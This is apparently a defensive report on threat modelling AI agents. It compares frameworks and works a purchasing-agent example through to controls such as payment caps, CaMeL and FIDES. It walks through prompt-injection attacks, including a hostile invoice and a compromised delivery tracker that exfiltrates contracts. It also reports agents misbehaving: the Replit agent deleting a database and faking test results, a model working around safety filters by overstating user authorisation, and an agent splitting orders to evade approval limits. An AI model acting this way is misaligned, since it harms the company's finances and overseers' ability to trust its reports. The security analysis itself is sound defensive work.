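| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation wins approval for a harmful act | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own account | Replit |

The categories overlap a good deal. Amazon Q and Replit are examples of tool misuse and rogue agents in this list, but OWASP's longer document, from the same month, puts both under supply chain attacks. A count of incidents per category would therefore be a poor guide to which risk is most common. The lists are more useful to a reviewer checking whether a finished threat model covers each entry.

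The Top 10 can also lead to requirements that an auditor can check. In May 2026, OWASP published a mapping, which Schneider reproduces, between the ten risks and AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. Two of its requirements, preventing unauthorised actions and restricting unsafe tool calls, each address the core of six risks. This supports the architect's emphasis on access, although the mapping "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

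MAESTRO, from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent's technology into seven layers:

1. **Foundation model:** the language model itself.
2. **Data operations:** document stores, retrieval and stored instructions.
3. **Agent frameworks:** the orchestration and tool definitions.
4. **Deployment infrastructure:** servers, networks and storage.
5. **Evaluation and observability:** logs, dashboards and the screens where people approve actions.
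6. **Security and compliance:** logins, permissions and secret keys.
7. **Agent ecosystem:** users, outside services and other agents.

MAESTRO is mainly useful for catching omissions. A team that has spent a week on prompt injection may find that nobody looked at layer 5, where an attacker could alter the logs. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has ten phases, from business context to a record of the remaining risk. Reviewers examine each layer and then seven patterns that cross layers, such as an invented fact that enters a document store and later triggers a tool call. To decide what to fix first, they multiply a threat's severity by its likelihood and by how much of the countermeasure is missing, then divide by the cost of the fix. Most of these inputs are ratings such as "Low" or "High", so the result is a rough order of work, not a measurement of risk.

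This analysis takes time. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, but did not base its own document on any formal method, partly because such methods can deter newcomers. Threat numbers can also confuse people because the same number can refer to different threats. OWASP uses T16 for the abuse of protocols between agents, while the MAESTRO playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* uses T16 to T47 for its own additions to an earlier OWASP list of fifteen threats. A report that cites "T16" should therefore include the source.

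MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups attackers' methods (*techniques*) by the aims they serve (*tactics*), such as gaining entry or taking data out, and includes case studies. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so staff who watch for intrusions can label an attack on an agent in a familiar way.

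The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, which recommends both OWASP and ATLAS, sorts risks into five groups that managers can understand without a diagram:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, like the procurement agent that could alter contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration:** the system is set up unsafely, like the support agent that relied on an old approval. Poor separation between agents then let the attacker move on to billing and refunds.
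- **Behaviour:** the agent acts in a way nobody wanted, as when it switches off security updates to improve uptime.
- **Structure:** the connections between parts spread a fault. In one scenario, agents pass vague subtasks around until the system runs short of resources. One then makes up a result, and the others accept it as true.
- **Accountability:** nobody can tell what went wrong. Several agents contribute to a mistaken payment, and the scattered logs do not show which of them caused it.

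The groups are not exclusive. The procurement agent also belongs under structure, because other agents trusted it without checking.

| Method | Unit of analysis | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A component or data flow | Possible threats at each point | Sequences of permitted steps, and honest errors |
| Attack tree | One attacker's goal | Routes to the goal, and where to block them | Goals nobody thought of |
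| OWASP's agentic threats | A capability, such as memory or tool use | Relevant threats with countermeasures | Ordinary software flaws, which other OWASP guides cover |
| OWASP Top 10 | A broad type of risk | A short list of priorities | How an attack moves through a particular system |
| MAESTRO | A layer of technology | A register of threats, and a check for gaps | Attacks across layers, if the team skips that step |
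| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's technique | Shared names for attacks | Harm without an attacker |
| Joint guidance | A group of organisational risks | An agenda for managers, with recommended practices | The details of any one design |

For a small agent, a data-flow diagram with the model on the untrusted side, one or two attack trees and a review against the Top 10 are probably enough. MAESTRO is more worthwhile when several teams own different layers and each may assume another has checked the rest.

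### Where the harm comes from

The same damage can have different causes, and a control that stops one cause may do nothing about another, so it helps to examine five causes separately.

**An outsider can plant text** that the agent later reads, without having an account or contacting the agent directly. In one of OWASP's scenarios, hidden instructions make an office assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant pays the wrong account. Login checks don't prevent this, because the employee is genuine. The architect has to limit what the agent can do after it reads such text, or require bank details to be verified through a separate channel.

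**A malicious user** has a legitimate account and uses the agent to exceed that account's limits. OWASP describes a customer who repeats a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until its memory records chartered flights as free. Filtering outside documents would not catch this, because the customer states the false rule in ordinary requests. The booking system should look up the price itself and check what the user is allowed to do.

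**A compromised tool or supplier.** An attacker altered the public code repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, adding an instruction for the assistant to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly released the altered version to thousands of developers, but the instruction did not work as intended. In this kind of attack, the malicious text arrives as part of the product. Buyers can approve specific versions and run new ones in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach.

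The GitHub incident shows how easily people confuse these sources. It involved a tool that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the tool could read private code as well as public issue reports, which anyone can write. An attacker only had to file a report containing instructions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the incident as a supply chain problem, but checking the tool's origin would not have helped, because the tool really came from GitHub.

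**Another agent.** Agents often take input from other agents they trust, so a fault in one can spread to the rest. OWASP describes an "infectious backdoor", where one compromised agent in a finance system passes malicious reasoning to the others until they approve payments they should refuse. A figure that an agent has made up can spread in the same way, without an attacker. The receiving agent's enforcement point should check every request, even if another agent has already approved it.

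An agent can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. In the Replit incident, according to OWASP, a coding agent invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. A filter for malicious text would not have helped, because there was no malicious text. Separate test and live systems would have protected the database, and a backup beyond the agent's reach would have made the deletion reversible.

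Methods that begin with a list of attackers tend to miss the harm an uncompromised agent can do by performing its task badly. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* lists outside attackers, malicious insiders, compromised agents, nation states and automated threats. The playbook covers mistakes by uncompromised agents only later, when the team works through OWASP's threats.

### The model as an insider

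Architects can cover all five sources by planning for a model that may do harm for any reason. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues for this in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), where he wants companies to treat models as they treat powerful insiders. A model need not be malicious to do harm, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. ASD's ACSC and its partners make the narrower point that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider that appears to work normally.

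Nadella's practical conclusion is close to Anderson's reference monitor. He argues that the controls on what a model can access and do must be outside the model, and that an authorised person must always be able to stop it mid-task. He also wants a tamper-proof record of every meaningful action, kept without relying on the model's own account. Companies can use one model to check another, but he warns that both may be opaque.

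The comparison helps mainly because managers already understand it. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, notes that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights over the company's money. Ability and authority are separate for employees, but Neely says that most companies grant an AI system both with a single click. Nadella has a commercial interest, since Microsoft sells models, agents and security products, but the argument does not depend on whose products a company buys.

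The analysis goes wrong if the company trusts the model as it would a person. Most clerks who find "forward the customer list to this address" in a customer's letter would recognise it as part of the letter, but a model may take it as an order. Employees also have wages, careers and reputations to lose and may go to prison for theft, but an architect cannot use these threats to control a model.

Failures are also more closely linked among agents than among people. A thief who sends a forged letter to every clerk in a department may fool a few, but one of the others will probably raise the alarm. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a text that misleads one is likely to mislead many, perhaps within minutes. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

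A good record is also weaker evidence about an agent than about an employee. A manager can give an employee more responsibility after five careful years, but a supplier may replace an agent's model overnight. The manager also cannot find out why a model did something simply by asking it. Nadella wants models to show their reasoning but concedes that nobody knows how to make that reasoning consistently reflect what the model does.

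In other ways an agent is easier to control than an employee. A company can start it afresh for each task, record everything it does, and let it see only one customer's record, conditions that few employees would accept. An architect who copies an employee's access rights for an agent therefore gives up some of the best protections available. Comparing agents to employees is much more useful for showing that controls are necessary than for deciding how tight to make them.

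### A quick test with three properties

A full threat model takes time, and many teams want to know early on whether a proposed agent is dangerous. Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a simple test. An agent is open to data theft if it combines three properties, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

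The untrusted content supplies the instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the communication sends that data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three breaks the attack. Willison distrusts products that instead claim to detect malicious text, because an attacker can keep rewording it, and a filter that catches 95% of attacks still lets some through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and widens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

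- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file or a customer record, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. Its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

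Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam message that instructs the assistant to collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. The designers can remove untrusted input (A) by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove access to private data (B). They can restrict outgoing mail (C) by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or by showing each draft to a person before it is sent.

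An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might research something on the internet without access to company data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The untrusted text is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. It should also lose the ability to change internal records, since that is part of property C too.

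The address agent has all three properties, because it reads customers' emails, opens their records and changes them. Under Meta's rule, an employee or a reliable automatic check should confirm each new address. The ten-day hold on refunds would not satisfy the rule by itself, because it limits what a thief gains from a wrong address but does not stop the agent from entering one.

Each property is harder to rule out than it looks. Willison points out that almost any web request can carry stolen data, including one made when the user clicks a link the agent provides. Trusted senders may forward a stranger's text or lose control of their accounts. Meta acknowledges that people also approve things without reading them.

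The more serious objection is that some pairs are unsafe too. Meta treats A and C together as safe, but Willison disputes this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), because an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without any private data. For example, OWASP describes an attacker who tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one. Willison adds that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

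An agent that combines B and C can also go wrong, even if it never reads a stranger's text. A coding agent with access to live systems could delete a database by mistake, as Replit's did. Meta says that its rule does not deal with agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it.

Memory creates a further problem because the rule applies to one session at a time. Suppose an agent with A and C reads a web page on Monday and saves a note that contains an attacker's text. On Tuesday, the same agent has B and C, and it reads the note while it has access to customer records. Each session follows the rule, but the attacker's text has reached an agent that can read private data and send it out. To prevent this, the architect has to treat the note as untrusted input on Tuesday, even though the agent wrote it.

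## What does a threat model of a purchasing agent look like?

A purchasing agent has all three properties in Meta's rule because it reads invoices from strangers, sees confidential contracts and commits the company's money. The procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners is one paragraph long, so an architect has to specify the components, paths and sums of money before anyone can decide whether to launch the agent.

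The agent in this example reads suppliers' emails and invoices, searches contracts, writes purchase orders and sends email. To save time, the project team has given it one account that can also edit contracts and supplier records and approve invoices for payment. About 60 invoices arrive each day, and the company's payment account holds £400,000. These figures, and any below without a named source, are illustrative.

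The agencies would limit agents to low-risk work, and this purchasing work is clearly not low-risk. The threat model should show how far a better design could lower the risk.

### The parts and the boundaries

| Part | What is at stake | Data flows | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Genuine invoices | Emails and attachments to the agent | Anyone who knows the address can write to it |
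| Staff requests | Each employee's spending limit | Requests to the agent, replies to the employee | The company knows who is asking, but each person has a different limit |
| Contract store | Confidential prices and terms | Search results to the agent, edits from it | Suppliers wrote much of the text |
| Finance system | Money, bank details, purchase orders | Orders, approvals and record changes from the agent | This is the last checkpoint before money leaves |
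| Outgoing mail | Confidential data | Messages from the agent to any address | Data leaves the company |
| Delivery tracker | Correct delivery dates | Order numbers to the tracker, dates to the agent | An outside firm controls the code |
| Model and orchestration | The agent's credentials | Text to the model, tool calls from it | An attacker's text may have shaped any tool call |
| Stock-planning agent | Correct stock levels | Order status from the purchasing agent | It accepts the status without checking |
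| Logs | Evidence of who did what | A record of every tool call | The agent should not be able to edit them |

The contract store is easy to put in the wrong place on such a list because it is inside the company. But a supplier can put a sentence in a contract that the agent will read months later.

Schneider recommends writing down each attacker's goal in the format product teams use for features, with a person, a wish and a result. One for this agent might be "As a fraudster, I want the agent to change a supplier's bank details, so that the company pays me." This prevents vague entries such as "attacker compromises the agent", because the team has to say who gains and how. The format works less well for unintended harm, so the architect has to look for that separately.

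### A hostile invoice

A fraudster knows that the company buys lamps from a firm called Brandt.

1. The fraudster emails an invoice for £18,000 from an address that resembles Brandt's. The amount matches a real order. A note on the invoice says that Brandt has changed banks and that customers should update their records before paying.
2. The orchestration extracts the text and adds it to the model's context, alongside the developer's instructions.
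3. The model produces a search for the order and finds that the goods and the price match.
4. The model produces a tool call to change Brandt's bank details. The finance system sees that the agent's account may edit supplier records, and makes the change.
5. The agent approves the invoice, and that evening the finance system pays £18,000 to the fraudster.
6. The agent reports that it has paid Brandt's invoice. Nobody notices anything until Brandt asks for its money a month later.

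The accounts team can't rely on the agent's report to reveal the fraud. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times across the competition. In one scenario, a marketing email could make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

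A filter for malicious instructions might not catch the note on the invoice either, because suppliers do change banks and the note looks like an ordinary business letter. It could also fool a person. The company needs to check whether the claim is true, for example by calling Brandt on a number it already has.

### A low-risk tool

The delivery tracker seems harmless because all it does is supply dates.

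1. The company approves the tracker after a brief review and installs it alongside the agent's other tools.
2. An attacker breaks into the tracker firm's server.
3. The agent asks when an order will arrive. The tracker returns a date, followed by text telling the model to look up the prices in three contracts and email them to a "logistics partner".
4. The model produces the searches and the email. The contract store and the mail system both accept the agent's credentials.
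5. A later reply from the tracker leads the agent to approve a false invoice. The stock-planning agent sees the approval and counts the goods as on their way.
6. The logs show a purchasing agent reading contracts, sending mail and approving invoices, which is its job.

The tracker had no access to contracts or money, but its output went to an agent that had access to both. The attack could be even simpler if the tracker runs where it can read the agent's credentials. The attacker could copy the credentials and use the agent's account directly, even if the model resisted every injected instruction.

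*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls the pattern in steps 3 and 4 "tool chain abuse". The agent is permitted to read contracts and to send mail, so a checkpoint that examines each call separately will allow both. Tallam proposes a checkpoint that tracks the session and can block outside mail once the agent has read something confidential. Tallam has built and measured the core of such a checkpoint but has not yet tested the whole architecture with a live agent. A purchasing agent would need a looser rule, because it often has to write to a supplier after reading that supplier's contract. The checkpoint could allow outside mail only to that supplier.

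Schneider suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each tool's description when the company approves it, then checking the fingerprint at every use. But he points out that a tool can change what it does without changing its description, as happens here. It would be safer for the orchestration to accept only a date from the tracker.

### An order that goes too far

Tom manages the office and may spend up to £500 without his manager's approval. He writes to the agent, "We need ten more meeting-room chairs by Monday. Please make sure they arrive."

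1. The agent finds the chairs in a supplier's contract at £240 each, or £2,400 in total.
2. It writes one order. The finance system holds the order because it exceeds £500, and Tom's manager is away until Tuesday.
3. The model still has Tom's deadline in its context, and it produces five orders for two chairs each, at £480 an order.
4. The finance system compares each order with the £500 limit and accepts all five.
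5. The chairs arrive on Monday, and the manager returns to find £2,400 charged to a budget that had £1,000 left.

Nobody attacked the agent, and Tom didn't ask it to get around the rule. The rule applied to any single order above £500, but the company wanted to control Tom's power to spend more than £500. Tallam calls this "approval evasion" and recommends attaching the approval to the power itself, so that every route to the same result requires it. Here, the finance system could add up all of Tom's orders over a week. For the system to identify his orders, the agent must pass on his identity in a form that the system can verify.

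Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) provides some evidence that models behave this way. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That figure can't predict how often a purchasing agent would split an order, because the tasks and permissions are different.

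### Why a 1% success rate is too high

Suppose each hostile invoice has a 1% chance of misleading the agent. Published rates are both higher and lower. In the competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, with an average of 4.82% for agents that used tools such as email and shopping systems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results for three models, which range from 2.94% to 3.77%. On a benchmark built from competition attacks, only 0.1% of single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and none succeeded in the benchmark's tool-use scenarios, even after 15 attempts.

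Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because participants in the competition could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. None of these rates is a forecast for a real company.

Each message fails with probability 0.99, so if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. The same formula gives the other entries in this table.

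| Chance per message | 10 messages | 50 messages | 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Sending 200 emails costs a fraudster almost nothing, and this company receives that many invoices in less than four days.

Real attempts are not independent, so the total chance of success can grow faster or more slowly than the formula predicts. It grows more slowly if an attacker merely repeats the same attacks. In tests that Anthropic reports, 0.4% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. Independence would imply 5.8% after 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 4.8%. VentureBeat reports a much larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, when it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would make success almost certain within 200 independent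 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6%. This is probably because some attacks hardly ever work in some situations, however often the attacker repeats them.

An attacker can overcome this by varying the text. If one wording of the false invoice never works and another works 2% of the time, the average success rate is 1%. A fraudster who picks one wording at random and sends it 200 times has a 49% chance of at least one success. Sending each wording 100 times raises the chance to 87%, and a fraudster who learns which one works and sends it all 200 times has a 98% chance.

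Adapting can have a far larger effect than in this example. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes tests from early 2025 in which staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and British colleagues wrote new attacks against one model. On tasks they had not used to develop the attacks, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. The model is now old, so the size of the increase may not apply to current ones.

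Dziemian and colleagues also repeated successful attacks on the models those attacks had first fooled. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to fool. A fraudster who finds a text that works may therefore have about an even chance with the next invoice, rather than 1%. The fraudster also knows when a text has worked, because the money arrives. It is therefore optimistic for a company to assume that each attempt by such a fraudster is independent of the last.

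### What a payment cap is worth

Since the company can't rule out a successful attack, it needs to limit how much one can cost. Without a cap, the agent could empty the payment account, a loss of £400,000 in one day. If the finance system accepts at most 20 payments a day from the agent without a person's approval, each of at most £500, the worst daily loss from unapproved payments is 20 × £500 = £10,000.

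The calculation holds only if the cap has no gaps:

- The finance system must enforce it, and the agent's account must have no power to change it.
- It must cover all copies of the agent together. Ten copies with separate caps could lose £100,000 a day.
- It must cover purchase orders as well as payments, because the company owes for goods it has ordered even if it has not yet paid.
- Someone must check the payments every day. A fraudster who stays just under the cap for 20 working days can take £200,000.

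The cap also creates work for reviewers. If 40 of the day's 60 invoices exceed £500 and each takes three minutes to check, someone spends two hours a day on approvals and may stop reading the invoices carefully. Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny when reviewers approve more than 95% of requests. However, most invoices are legitimate, so even careful reviewers will approve nearly all of them. Adding a few fake invoices would be a better test of whether reviewers are paying attention.

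The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. For small payments, a fixed limit seems better because it costs less to run, and an invoice that misleads one agent may well mislead the others.

### Controls and owners

The architect can now assign each path a control that prevents it, a control that detects it if prevention fails, and a person who accepts the remaining risk. A real threat model would identify these people by name rather than job title.

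| Path | Preventive control | Detecting control | Residual risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile invoice | The agent cannot edit bank details. Staff phone the supplier on a known number before changing them | Someone outside the accounts team reviews a daily list of changed details and first payments to new accounts | A caller deceives the staff too, or a real supplier sends small false bills | Finance director |
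| Compromised delivery tracker | The tracker runs without the agent's credentials and can return only a date. The agent can read contracts but not edit them, and can write only to the supplier it is dealing with | An alert goes out when the agent opens contracts unrelated to the current order. The agent cannot edit the logs | False delivery dates disrupt planning | Head of procurement |
| Order beyond the requester's limit | The finance system adds up each person's orders over a week and applies that person's limit | Managers receive a weekly list of orders made in their staff's names, with those just under the limit marked | The agent buys something unnecessary within the limit | Head of the department that pays |

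Most of the preventive controls remove access that the agent does not need. For example, it has to search contracts but has no reason to edit them. The detective controls use records from the finance system and the contract store, because the agent's account of its work may be wrong. The agencies similarly recommend comparing what agents report with system logs.

### Which change removes the most risk

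The company may not be able to make every change before launch, so it helps to compare them one at a time.

| Single change | Worst daily loss (illustrative) | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | £400,000 | All three paths |
| A model that hostile text misleads a tenth as often | £400,000 | The chance of a success in 200 messages falls from 87% to 18%, but stolen credentials and split orders remain |
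| Isolating the delivery tracker | £400,000 | Hostile invoices and split orders |
| Paying only into bank accounts that staff have verified | £400,000 | A stranger can no longer collect the money, but the agent can still overpay or over-order from real suppliers |
| A cap on unapproved payments and orders | £10,000 | Small losses every day until someone notices, and larger ones if a person approves a false invoice |

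The cap removes the most financial risk, because it applies to all three paths and works whether the cause is an attack, a stolen credential or a mistake. If one success leads to one worst-case day, the expected loss from 200 hostile messages is 87% of £400,000, or about £350,000. The better model reduces this to about £72,000, and the cap reduces it to about £8,700. To match the cap, the model would have to be misled by only about one hostile message in 9,000.

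That comparison assumes that people catch every false invoice above £500. They may not, since Brandt's invoice matched a real order and looked normal except for the bank details. Verifying bank accounts should be the next change because it protects the large payments that people approve.

Neither change protects the contracts. A supplier that learns its competitors' prices could cost the company more than £10,000 in a single negotiation, and the finance system would have no payment to block. The company has to prevent that loss by limiting which contracts the agent can open and whom it can write to.

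## Which designs limit the damage when the model is misled?

The finance system enforces the purchasing agent's payment cap, so the cap holds even when an invoice misleads the model. Architects can protect much more than payments this way. Several published designs limit what a model can do if hostile text misleads it.

### Why the model and its filters are not enough

A company could choose a model that resists hostile text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated office, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks. Without other protection, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded.

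That last result, zero successes in 949 attempts, is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, 200 independent emails would have a 55% chance of at least one success. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that its results don't show how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Adaptive testing has defeated many published filters and training methods, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

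A better filter is unlikely to solve the problem either, because a model, unlike a database, can't receive commands separately from other text. David C, who drew this comparison with SQL injection, warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as SQL injection. Engineers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built many websites without protecting them against it.

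He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would allow the stranger to do. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) starts from the same worst case as David C, in which an attacker controls the agent's tools, and counts only controls that still hold as guarantees. He gives no measurements for his framework, but this is a useful test for any design. Filters are still worth having because they reduce successful attacks, but the limit on worst-case damage should not depend on them.

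### Six patterns, and what each gives up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns for building agents that resist these attacks. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so every pattern restricts what the agent can do.

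The strictest pattern is the *action selector*. The model translates a request into actions from a list that developers wrote in advance, and never sees the results. A customer service agent might only show a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Because the model never reads the order record, text in the record can't mislead it. However, the developers have to anticipate every useful action. This agent could send Ms Okafor a link to a change-of-address form, but it couldn't take the new address from her email.

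*Plan-then-execute* requires an agent to choose its actions before it reads untrusted data. If a user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss before it opens the calendar. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or a recipient, though it can change the body of the email. The agent also can't change its plan if it finds something unexpected. Even a short plan may let an attacker do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may only find and move files; hostile text could still make it put confidential files on a public network drive.

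In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each item. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Each copy reads one file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. Another model uses these answers to arrange the email. An attacker can still write a file that tricks a copy into labelling it an invoice, which gets the file sent to accounts, but a fake invoice would have the same result. The pattern works for jobs that divide into separate items with short answers. It doesn't work for comparing two contracts, because no copy sees both.

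The *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model to plan and call tools, and a quarantined model with no tools to read untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a letter, ordinary code stores it under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model can then send a message to `$VAR` without seeing the address. Instructions in the letter therefore never reach the model that can call tools. However, the privileged model cannot react to anything in the letter, and the stored address may still be the attacker's.

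In *code-then-execute*, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program, which can call tools and send text to quarantined models. The program can include loops and conditions, so it can handle more varied tasks than a fixed list of steps. It still can't do anything the privileged model didn't plan for. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at the results and decide to run another query.

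*Context minimisation* deals with hostile requests, whereas the patterns so far mostly deal with hostile documents. These requests include ones that an innocent user has copied from an attacker's website. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text designed to extract a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. The added text can't influence the quote, but the model also can't use any legitimate detail left out of the search.

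Architects can combine patterns, but the patterns don't suit every job. In ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that three patterns suit an email and calendar assistant, but only the dual LLM pattern suits a software engineering agent.

### How data can carry its origin

Most of these patterns prevent hostile text from choosing the agent's actions, but some still let it supply the details, so a planned payment could go to a fraudster's account. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a check on the details. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL combines the dual LLM pattern with labels on every value that record where it came from and who may read it.

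Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to pay Brandt's latest invoice, which is the fraudster's.

1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the account number and the total, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and marks the text as coming from an outside sender.
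3. The quarantined model extracts the account number and the total. The interpreter gives both values the same mark, because they came from the email.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter runs the company's rule for the payment tool. The rule accepts only account numbers from the company's supplier file. This number came from an email, so the rule refuses the call and gives the reason.

A program that takes the account number from the supplier file would pass the check and pay the real Brandt. The note asking the company to update Brandt's bank details has no effect, because the privileged model never reads it and so can't add the update to the program.

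These rules need to be written carefully. An example rule in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper rejects a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Under that rule, the agent could never pay a total it had read from an invoice, so the company would have to take the amount from its own purchase order.

CaMeL is a form of *information-flow control*, in which software labels data and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present Microsoft's version, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES gives each piece of data an *integrity* label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a *confidentiality* label, which lists the people who may read it.

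When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. A summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is untrusted. For confidentiality, the software limits the readers to people who may read every source document. If Alice, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules then cover most tool calls:

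- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

The model's context has a label too. If the agent read an untrusted email, the whole context would become untrusted, and the first rule would block every later consequential action. FIDES therefore replaces the email's text with a variable name, as in the dual LLM pattern, but leaves trusted data visible. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, which writes its program in advance, the FIDES planner chooses one step at a time and can read a variable's contents if it has to. Once it does, it can no longer take consequential actions on its own.

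FIDES also lets the planner have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. The answer is technically untrusted, but one bit can hardly contain an instruction, so a company may decide to let the planner act on it. A second query can then extract the date and names and pass them to the calendar without showing them to the planner.

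These labels leave some gaps. Hostile text can still make a quarantined model produce an empty or false summary. FIDES controls only the direct movement of data, so if an agent contacts a supplier only when a secret budget is large enough, someone who sees the message can infer something about the budget. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

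### What the AgentDojo tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded when FIDES enforced its rules. Enforcing the rules was essential, because 21 attacks succeeded when FIDES only hid untrusted text.

The zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, so it must work out which fields a stranger could write to. If it marks the contract store as trusted, any sentence a supplier puts in a contract will pass every check.

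Security also had a large cost in completed tasks, even when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | No protection | Rules alone | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On a simple average, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the agent with the rules alone 42%, and the agent with FIDES 50%. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered only part of the loss. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

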